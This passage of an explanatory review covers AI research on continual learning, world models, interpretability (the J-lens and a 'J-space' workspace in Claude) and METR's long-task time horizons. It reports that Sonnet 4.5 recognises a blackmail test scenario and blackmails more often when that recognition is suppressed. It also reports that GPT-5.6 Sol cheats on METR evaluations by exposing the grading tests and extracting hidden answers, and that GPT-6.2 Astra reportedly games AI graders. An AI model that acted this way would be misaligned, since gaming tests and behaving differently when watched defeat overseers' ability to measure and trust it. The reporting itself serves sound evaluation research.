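where S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how gradual the climb is. For Opus 4.8 the fitted values were 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93, which gives a score of about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. But a score can rise like this simply because the model has had more time to work on the same problem. To isolate learning, one would have to compare it with a model that spent just as long but kept losing its memory.

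*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared how five agents performed when they kept one session across a series of related machine learning problems and when they started a new session for each problem. They usually had 30 minutes per problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale when they had kept their session. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience helped the agents reach a good solution sooner, but seldom a better one. The time saved would still be valuable to a company that pays for computing by the hour, but the result is less encouraging for anyone hoping that agents will build on one discovery to make the next.

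The results may be mixed because agents carry over facts much better than judgement. They can write down that prices are in cents, but it is harder to write down when to retreat in a card game. The poker result doesn't fully fit this explanation, since an opponent's habits might take one sentence to describe, though the agent has to notice them first.

Giving the agents better notes helps show whether they fail to notice lessons or fail to use them. When Epoch AI gave its models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. Their totals remained far below the expert's 20. Epoch AI called the effect modest, but later reported a larger one from a guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions. So part of the problem is that the models write poor notes, and they gain more from good notes when those notes leave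 less to their judgement.

### Training the weights between jobs

Developers can also adjust the weights as new material arrives. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a small language model, Qwen3-8B, some of which changed its instructions and others its weights. The model learned three unrelated subjects in turn, from 500 examples of each, without returning to earlier ones. The subjects were using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology.

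GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions and keeps its weights fixed, learned fastest. Its score on financial questions rose by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. This was catastrophic forgetting even though the weights hadn't changed, because the new instructions had displaced the old ones.

Self-distillation did best at keeping all three subjects. In its original form, it works like this:

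1. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with a worked demonstration.
2. Another copy, the student, sees only the question.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the probabilities it gives to possible answers move closer to the teacher's.

The student learns from the demonstration, but its other behavior changes little because its teacher is nearly the same model. In the three-subject experiment, the teacher was the model from the end of the previous stage. This method was the only one that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

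The same caution became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, trained the model on the new versions, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. When trained with self-distillation, the model was slow to replace outdated facts, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing".

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled changed facts best. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average while limiting how far the model can drift. This works only if the scores are reliable, and the researchers found the method sensitive to noisy ones.

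All these methods used prepared lessons with known answers, which a deployed agent seldom gets. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested a setting closer to learning on the job. They turned ARC-AGI-1 puzzles into a series of 200 problems based on 25 rules. Each rule appeared eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the learner could not reuse a remembered answer. It lost one point for each wrong answer or demonstration, and 16 points for failing a problem. At the end, the researchers stopped the learning and tested the learner on new grids for the 25 old rules and on 100 puzzles it had never seen.

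One experiment used a method called DAgger to train the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as the teacher. The student chose its own moves in a puzzle, mistakes included. The teacher then wrote what it would have done in each situation the student had reached, using expert advice that the student never saw. Between puzzles, training adjusted a small LoRA add-on to make the student's replies more like the teacher's.

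The table shows how much of its usual cost the small model saved, compared with a version that forgot everything after each puzzle.

| What the small model kept | Saved on old rules | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | little or nothing |
| Demonstrations it had already paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A stored program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Weights trained on the teacher's replies | 57% | 29% |

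When the model had already seen a rule, a stored program worked at least as well as training its weights, but only training helped much with new puzzles. The model improved further on new puzzles when it learned from two or four users at once, because their puzzles were more varied.

Giving the small model the expert advice as text saved only 3% on old rules, while training it on the replies of a teacher that had read the same advice saved 57%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the weights can hold something that notes can't. However, the small model may just be bad at following written advice. GLM-5.3 Flash, with no training, saved 12% with its own notes and 74% once it had the advice. On new puzzles, though, even GLM with the advice saved only 7%, which could be chance.

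The method also needs a better model to copy, so it can't improve the best model in the world. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, but neither worked. Self-distillation had succeeded with the three school-like subjects, where the model received correct examples. Here the model mostly received right-or-wrong feedback, as a deployed system often would, which may be why self-distillation failed.

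Google's Titans design builds the ability to learn into the network itself. According to Transformer, the main model stays frozen while a small memory module beside it changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. But a system can change its weights during use without retaining what it learns. In-place TTT, one of the eight methods tested on Qwen3-8B, adjusts weights while reading an input and resets them before the next one, so it carries nothing over between inputs.

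### Does the learning have to reach the weights?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents and then rejects the opposing argument that models may not need to learn in that sense. Training takes vastly more examples than a person would need, but one training run serves billions of sessions. Models also already learn quickly within a session from the information they are given. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a large enough context window could hold six months of work experience.

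Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window holds 2 million tokens. Spread over six months, or about 130 working days, that is some 15,000 tokens a day, a fifth of a novel. That might be enough for a clerk's emails, but an agent that reads code or documents all day would fill the window well before the six months were over. Windows may grow, though, and a summary of the six months could be enough for many jobs.

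Patel has three replies. First, models tend to get worse as the context fills up. He takes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to mean that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare them for long ones. Second, storing every experience word for word becomes unmanageable, whereas people compress what they learn, which he thinks is part of how they understand it. Third, most of the useful information about a job appears only once the model is doing it. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a company's computing is used to serve users, and none of that work currently improves the model.

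The experiments partly support both sides. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping the whole history did about as well as any memory system, as the long-context camp would expect, but even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. Continual-ARC's new puzzles support Patel's point about compression, since only training produced much general improvement on them. But that experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights. Settling the dispute would require testing the same frontier model on the same series of jobs, once with a very long context and once with its weights updated by training.

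Some of the disagreement is about how much the gap matters. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models without continual learning could still transform the world. Both could be right about the economy even if Patel is right about what general intelligence requires.

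Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed make a more basic argument for continual learning, which they call the "big world hypothesis". The world is so much larger than any agent in it that no agent can learn everything beforehand, so it has to keep learning about whatever part of the world it is in. If they are right, better pretraining reduces the need for later learning but never removes it. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design in which the system manages its own learning. One part learns by watching, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to switch between them. The design is only a proposal, so it suggests what the missing component might be but gives no evidence that it would work.

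Companies also have a reason to keep the weights frozen even if a good method for updating them exists. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and ordinary users could gradually wear away its original training. A company would have to decide whose corrections to accept, and it would need to test a model that changes every day.

### The forecast for 2026

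In August 2025, as Transformer reports, Amodei said his company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Tests published late in 2026 don't show that this has happened. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, gave AI systems 120 simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own coding harness, did best, completing 47.7% of the assignments. That score is a poor measure of learning, because an agent that fails one assignment never sees the ones after it, and a strong model could pass many assignments without learning anything. All 17 systems ran with frozen weights and relied on their harnesses for memory. Two November studies, by Qin and colleagues and by Lenton and colleagues, found that saved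 experience mostly made systems faster and that notes mostly didn't help with new puzzles.

The evidence on the newest models is thin. Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems on 25 November, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI stopped publishing its charts of learning in Earthborne Rangers in September and now analyses those experiments internally. A company may also have an undisclosed method. Douglas's forecast looks wrong on the public record, but Amodei's milder one is still open. The successes with small models make Amodei's forecast a little more plausible, since they show that training can add lasting skills without erasing old ones, at least over a few hundred puzzles or three short courses.

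## Experiments on world models and inspection of networks

A model with frozen weights could still handle most situations if those weights held a good world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict and plan. A person uses one to predict, without having to try it, that a cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models lack a good world model.

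### What text leaves out

LeCun doubts that a system trained on text can get a firm grasp of the physical world, because text consists of separate tokens, whereas the world is continuous and far richer than any description of it. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that an autonomous system needs a component that infers what it can't currently observe and predicts what would follow from a series of imagined actions. Whereas a language model predicts the next token, this component computes *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the present state, *a* an action and *s*′ the resulting state. For a cup, *s* might be "near the edge", *a* a push and *s*′ "on the floor".

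LeCun's alternative to today's language models is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting a compressed internal summary of the missing parts of its input instead of every pixel.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, add that the same words can describe many situations. "The cup is on the table" leaves open how close the cup is to the edge, and more text of that kind may never resolve this. They concede that researchers have found representations of objects, spatial relations and simple physical regularities inside language models, but object that nothing in next-token training forces these representations to be consistent.

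Defenders of language models reply that training can produce a world model without anyone designing one. If tracking where the cup is reduces prediction error, training will favour weights that track it. Both sides can therefore accept that some representation exists, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to use.

Alaswad and colleagues tested this with FLUX, a new game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator with an explicit record of the game's state and trained agents on it by reinforcement learning. Those agents won about 79% of their games, while language models that worked from the text won 11%. The agents had also practiced the game, so the gap can't be attributed to the record alone. Giving the language models the same record on every turn would have helped separate the effect of the record from that of practice.

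Robots would test LeCun's argument more directly, because a robot in a stranger's kitchen has to predict what unfamiliar objects will do when it moves them. Companies have already built video-trained simulators for robots to plan with, including Meta's V-JEPA 2 and Nvidia's Cosmos. But Zidan and colleagues list two persistent problems with these world models: small prediction errors build up over time, and what a system learns in simulation may not carry over to reality.

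### Four videos of a rolling ball

Developmental psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events and timing how long they stare. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for machines. Its videos test whether a system detects violations of four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other.

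The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it:

| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Possible | Impossible |
| Obstacle in the way | Impossible | Possible |

A system that looks only for the obstacle gets two of the four right, and so does one that looks only at the ball's course. A system has to connect the obstacle with the ball's course to beat 50%.

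Bordes and colleagues asked chatbot-style models whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, such as V-JEPA, they measured "surprise" as the gap between each prediction and what happened next. An impossible event should produce a larger error than the matching possible one.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
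| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.8% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

The models' scores on the new test are on the high side, because the table gives only each model's best run, and most models had about a dozen runs with different settings. The scores also date from 2025, so they don't show whether a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra would do better.

These results support LeCun's account of the problem more than his proposed solution. V-JEPA follows his design and scored almost perfectly on the original test, which used simple scenes. On realistic scenes, where the camera moved and objects stayed hidden for longer, it did no better than GPT-4o. Bordes and colleagues work at Meta, which also built V-JEPA, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

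A low score doesn't prove that a model fails to understand physics, though. The video predictors typically handle 16 to 32 frames at a time, and the videos last around ten seconds. If 16 frames cover a whole video, the model sees fewer than two frames a second and the motion becomes jerky. If they cover a shorter stretch, the model may lose track of an object that stays hidden for too long. A wrong answer could therefore come from limited memory, poor visual perception or a poor understanding of physics, much as poor visual perception could account for failures on visual puzzles.

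### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't handle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

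They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems it was almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.)

Next, they briefly trained the network further on the true force on each planet in our solar system at 1% of the recorded points, then had it predict the force at the rest. Countless patterns fit a few examples, so how a learner fills the gaps shows what it assumes. A physicist would assume Newton's law. The network predicted the forces poorly, even though it had predicted the planets' paths well.

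The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The program found a different wrong formula in each of five samples. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include distance, so doubling a planet's distance from its sun would leave the pull unchanged. Under Newton's law, the pull would fall to a quarter. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

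The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, not that it contains five laws of gravity. A program that searches for a formula in poor predictions will probably return a different one for each sample, because the errors differ.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction can hide such a gap. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues then trained one of these networks to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. Its earlier training had rewarded it only for the parts of the board that affect which moves are legal.

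The researchers also gave three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but didn't identify the missing numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so the likely problem here was failing to recognise that it applied.

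### Finding out what went wrong

Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given each interval its own token. The network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map, in which points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent distances reliably is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

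Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates instead of tokens. This made errors build up quickly, and the predicted planets flew off to infinity or fell into the sun. The researchers therefore added small random errors to the training data to teach the networks to recover. These networks then predicted better than the token version, but they still didn't favour Newton's law.

The last change was to shorten the context window. Newton's law needs only the two latest positions:

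next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12. With no force it would reach 14 next, and a pull that shortens the step by 1 brings it to 13. Older positions add nothing to this prediction. When the network was given only the last two positions, the researchers could read the forces from its internal numbers with an *R*² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the *R*² fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. This network predicted the orbit as Kepler did, by fitting a curve to past positions and extending it.

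The network without Newton's law also predicted future positions better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have picked it. LeCun's critics can point out that an ordinary network learned the forces without anyone programming them in, though only after people who knew the answer had arranged the training to suit it. Nobody could do that for a law that is still unknown. The orbits were also simpler than Vafa's, with one planet and the same gravitational strength every time.

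Liu and colleagues found the forces inside their network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether theirs would use the law on a new task. Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Forces could be recovered even from the Kepler-like network, with an *R*² of 0.9.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

Researchers can show that a network uses a representation by changing that representation and observing how the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

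For each token, a language model carries a long list of numbers through its layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into scores for every possible next token. The researchers wanted to read the list halfway through, so they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

1. They measure how a tiny change to the numbers in a middle layer would alter the final numbers, both at that token and at later ones.
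2. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts. If a small change raises the score of "spider" by three units in one prompt and by one in another, its average effect is two.
3. They apply the averaged effect to the numbers in a new prompt, which gives a ranked list of the words those numbers tend to make the model produce, now or later.

The lens takes a list of numbers *h* from a given layer and computes softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)). *J* is the table of averaged effects, *norm* rescales the result, *W* is the model's own conversion from numbers to word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

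In one test, researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal numbers and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

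They ran a similar test on rhymes. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose rhyme words before writing the line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a poem whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been choosing its words to suit an ending it had not yet written.

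The model's choice of a rhyme a few words ahead is good evidence that a next-token predictor can plan, even though it writes one token at a time. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of planning LeCun has in mind, because choosing a rhyme requires no knowledge of how objects move, and the model never has to revise its plan in response to unexpected events.

### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory is an attempt to explain why people can report and reason about only a little of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture and breathing, but can describe an image that pops into their head. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly in isolation. When one result enters a shared workspace, many other processes can read it. The workspace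 is small, so possible contents compete for a place. In one version of the theory, the winner takes over suddenly, which is called ignition.

Some of those who think a mind needs such a workspace might have expected language models to lack one, since nobody designed it into them. Gurnee and colleagues call the small set of combinations that the J-lens can pick out the J-space, and they report that it has several features of a workspace:

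- It is useful only in the middle of the network, from a little over a third of the way through until shortly before the end. The final layers mostly prepare the next word.
- About 25 word directions are active there at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained visible.
- Many parts of the network read from it. The next layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent.
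- When the researchers fed in a mixture of two country names, the early layers followed the proportions of the mixture. Where the workspace begins, the model settled on one country or the other, somewhat like ignition.

They also suppressed the J-space to see what the model could do without it. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text rather than the J-space.

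The evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning is strong, but calling it a global workspace requires more caution. In the brain, signals return through loops, while information in a language model passes through the layers in one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processes feeding the workspace, and they say that the J-space shares many of a workspace's functions but only some of its structure. The lens detects only concepts that match a single token, and it may miss content in the early layers. Its link with what the model can report is partly built in, because it searches for numbers that tend to make the model produce words. The results on reasoning and on France are therefore more informative than those on reporting.

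Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* came from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In their contribution, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they discussed the report with an Anthropic researcher while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and notes that the work doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

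### Present but unused

The J-lens can also show a concept that has no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked about it. When they swapped the "Spanish" representation for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who had only read the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model was relying on the same representation both times.

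The opposite mistake is also possible, because a blank reading from the lens is weak evidence that a component is missing. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, yet the lens showed no line lengths until the researchers asked for the length outright. The model clearly had the information all along, in a form that the lens didn't detect.

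Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed 28 directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it identified the test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Removing concepts like "experiment" may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways, but the original result had clearly depended on more than the model's principles. The model still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

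Researchers could combine the two methods on the rolling ball. Suppose a model's answer is that a ball can pass through a brick, but the lens shows both "brick" and "collision". Then the model has represented both the obstacle and the collision, and the fault lies in how it uses that information. If "brick" never appears, the model may have failed to recognize the brick, or the lens may have missed the model's representation of it. Asking the model to identify the brick in a still picture would help to tell which.

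## Measurements of long tasks and reliability

A day of programming takes hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on earlier ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well agents handle such long tasks. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

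### From human hours to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
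2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for successes that involved cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Together these imply that *b* is about 0.8, which fixes the rest of the curve:

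| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

The top row is only what the formula implies. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

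### Slips, repairs and dead ends

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that each step is another chance to fail. If a job has *n* steps and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. The job length at which half of attempts succeed rises from about 69 steps to about 693, so cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate.

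Programmers make many mistakes but fix most of them. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step job about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But errors can also make later steps worse, for instance if an agent misreads a specification and builds on the misreading for hours. Some errors can't be undone, such as a mistaken email already sent to a customer.

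METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit the simple model either. If every step had the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed in all six on only about one task in 64.

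Many of the failures therefore depended on the task and were not random slips. Tasks that an agent fails every time are a better place to look for missing abilities than tasks it sometimes solves. The pattern also affects how useful an agent is to an employer at its 50% horizon. An employer who can check the result with little work might accept a 50% success rate and run the agent again after a failure, but a retry is unlikely to help with a task that the agent always fails. If checking takes a lot of work, the 80% horizon is more relevant, though even there the agent fails one time in five.

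### At the edge of the test suite

The 50% horizon has grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists most of these rounded figures:

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours |

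The same model, GPT-5, has a higher figure here than before because METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026. With the new suite, METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in the original study. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) warned at the time that such choices mattered more as models approached the limits of the suite.

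Those limits make the last rows of the table very uncertain. A good measurement needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because as of January METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

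Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, at about four hours according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR has found similar growth at both success rates, so the choice between them matters more for judging what a model can be trusted to do now than for judging how fast it is improving.

### Three values for one model

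In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

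The horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent solves three long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those four tasks are left out. Without cheating, the agent might have solved all four or none. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other six. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

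METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill, so cheating is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability to do the task. A better test would close the loophole and run the same task again. If the model then solved it, the original problem was what the model was trying to achieve. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a test could also vary the wording separately. The problem may extend beyond formal tests, although the example here is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But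 Its Head Gets Dumb* described GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted.

### Work that tests can't judge

Automated tests can check whether a repaired function returns the right answers. The maintainer who decides which changes an open-source project accepts also cares whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. An agent might, for example, pass every test by writing a new date converter when the project already has one.

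In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools made them faster. This was hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in time horizons. METR then began comparing whether agents' work passed tests with how good it was when judged as a whole. Agents did substantially worse on the second standard, so part of the explanation may be that passing tests is easier.

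A follow-up in 2026 used SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs with automatic tests. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, often for poor code quality or broken conventions. If they rejected half at every task length, no agent could have a 50% horizon for acceptable code, because even an agent that passed every test would have only half its changes accepted. These rejections may be less serious than they appear, since maintainers also send human contributors' work back for changes, and an agent might fix the problem on a second attempt.

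These rejections are also only weak evidence that the models can't write good code. A new employee breaks conventions that nobody has explained and then learns them, whereas an agent with fixed weights has to find them in its context window every time. An evaluator could add the project's unwritten conventions to the instructions and count how many rejections disappear.

The gap between tests and ordinary work has persisted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam puts the horizon for such tasks at an 80% success rate at only 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from METR's measurements give a figure 33 times as long. Some of this difference comes from timing different people,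 since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but that would still leave a threefold gap. Tests of office work also suggest a gap. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

METR has started to include work of this kind. Its suite now has longer tasks, so it can measure performance on longer work than the old one could. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities AI research needs have also become harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every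 3.6 months.

METR also has more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may lack some ability that people call judgement, or they may have had little chance to practise it because no program can mark the answers.

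### Why computer use lags

Software tasks are also unrepresentative of what people do on computers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth there, but the horizons differed widely.

On OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, agents fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in June 2026. Later scores that give credit for partial progress are not comparable with this figure. For example, if each task had five independent parts and an agent got each part right 72.6% of the time, its partial-credit score would be 72.6%, but it would complete only about 20% of the tasks. A rise from 20.6% to above 70% could therefore come entirely from the change in scoring.

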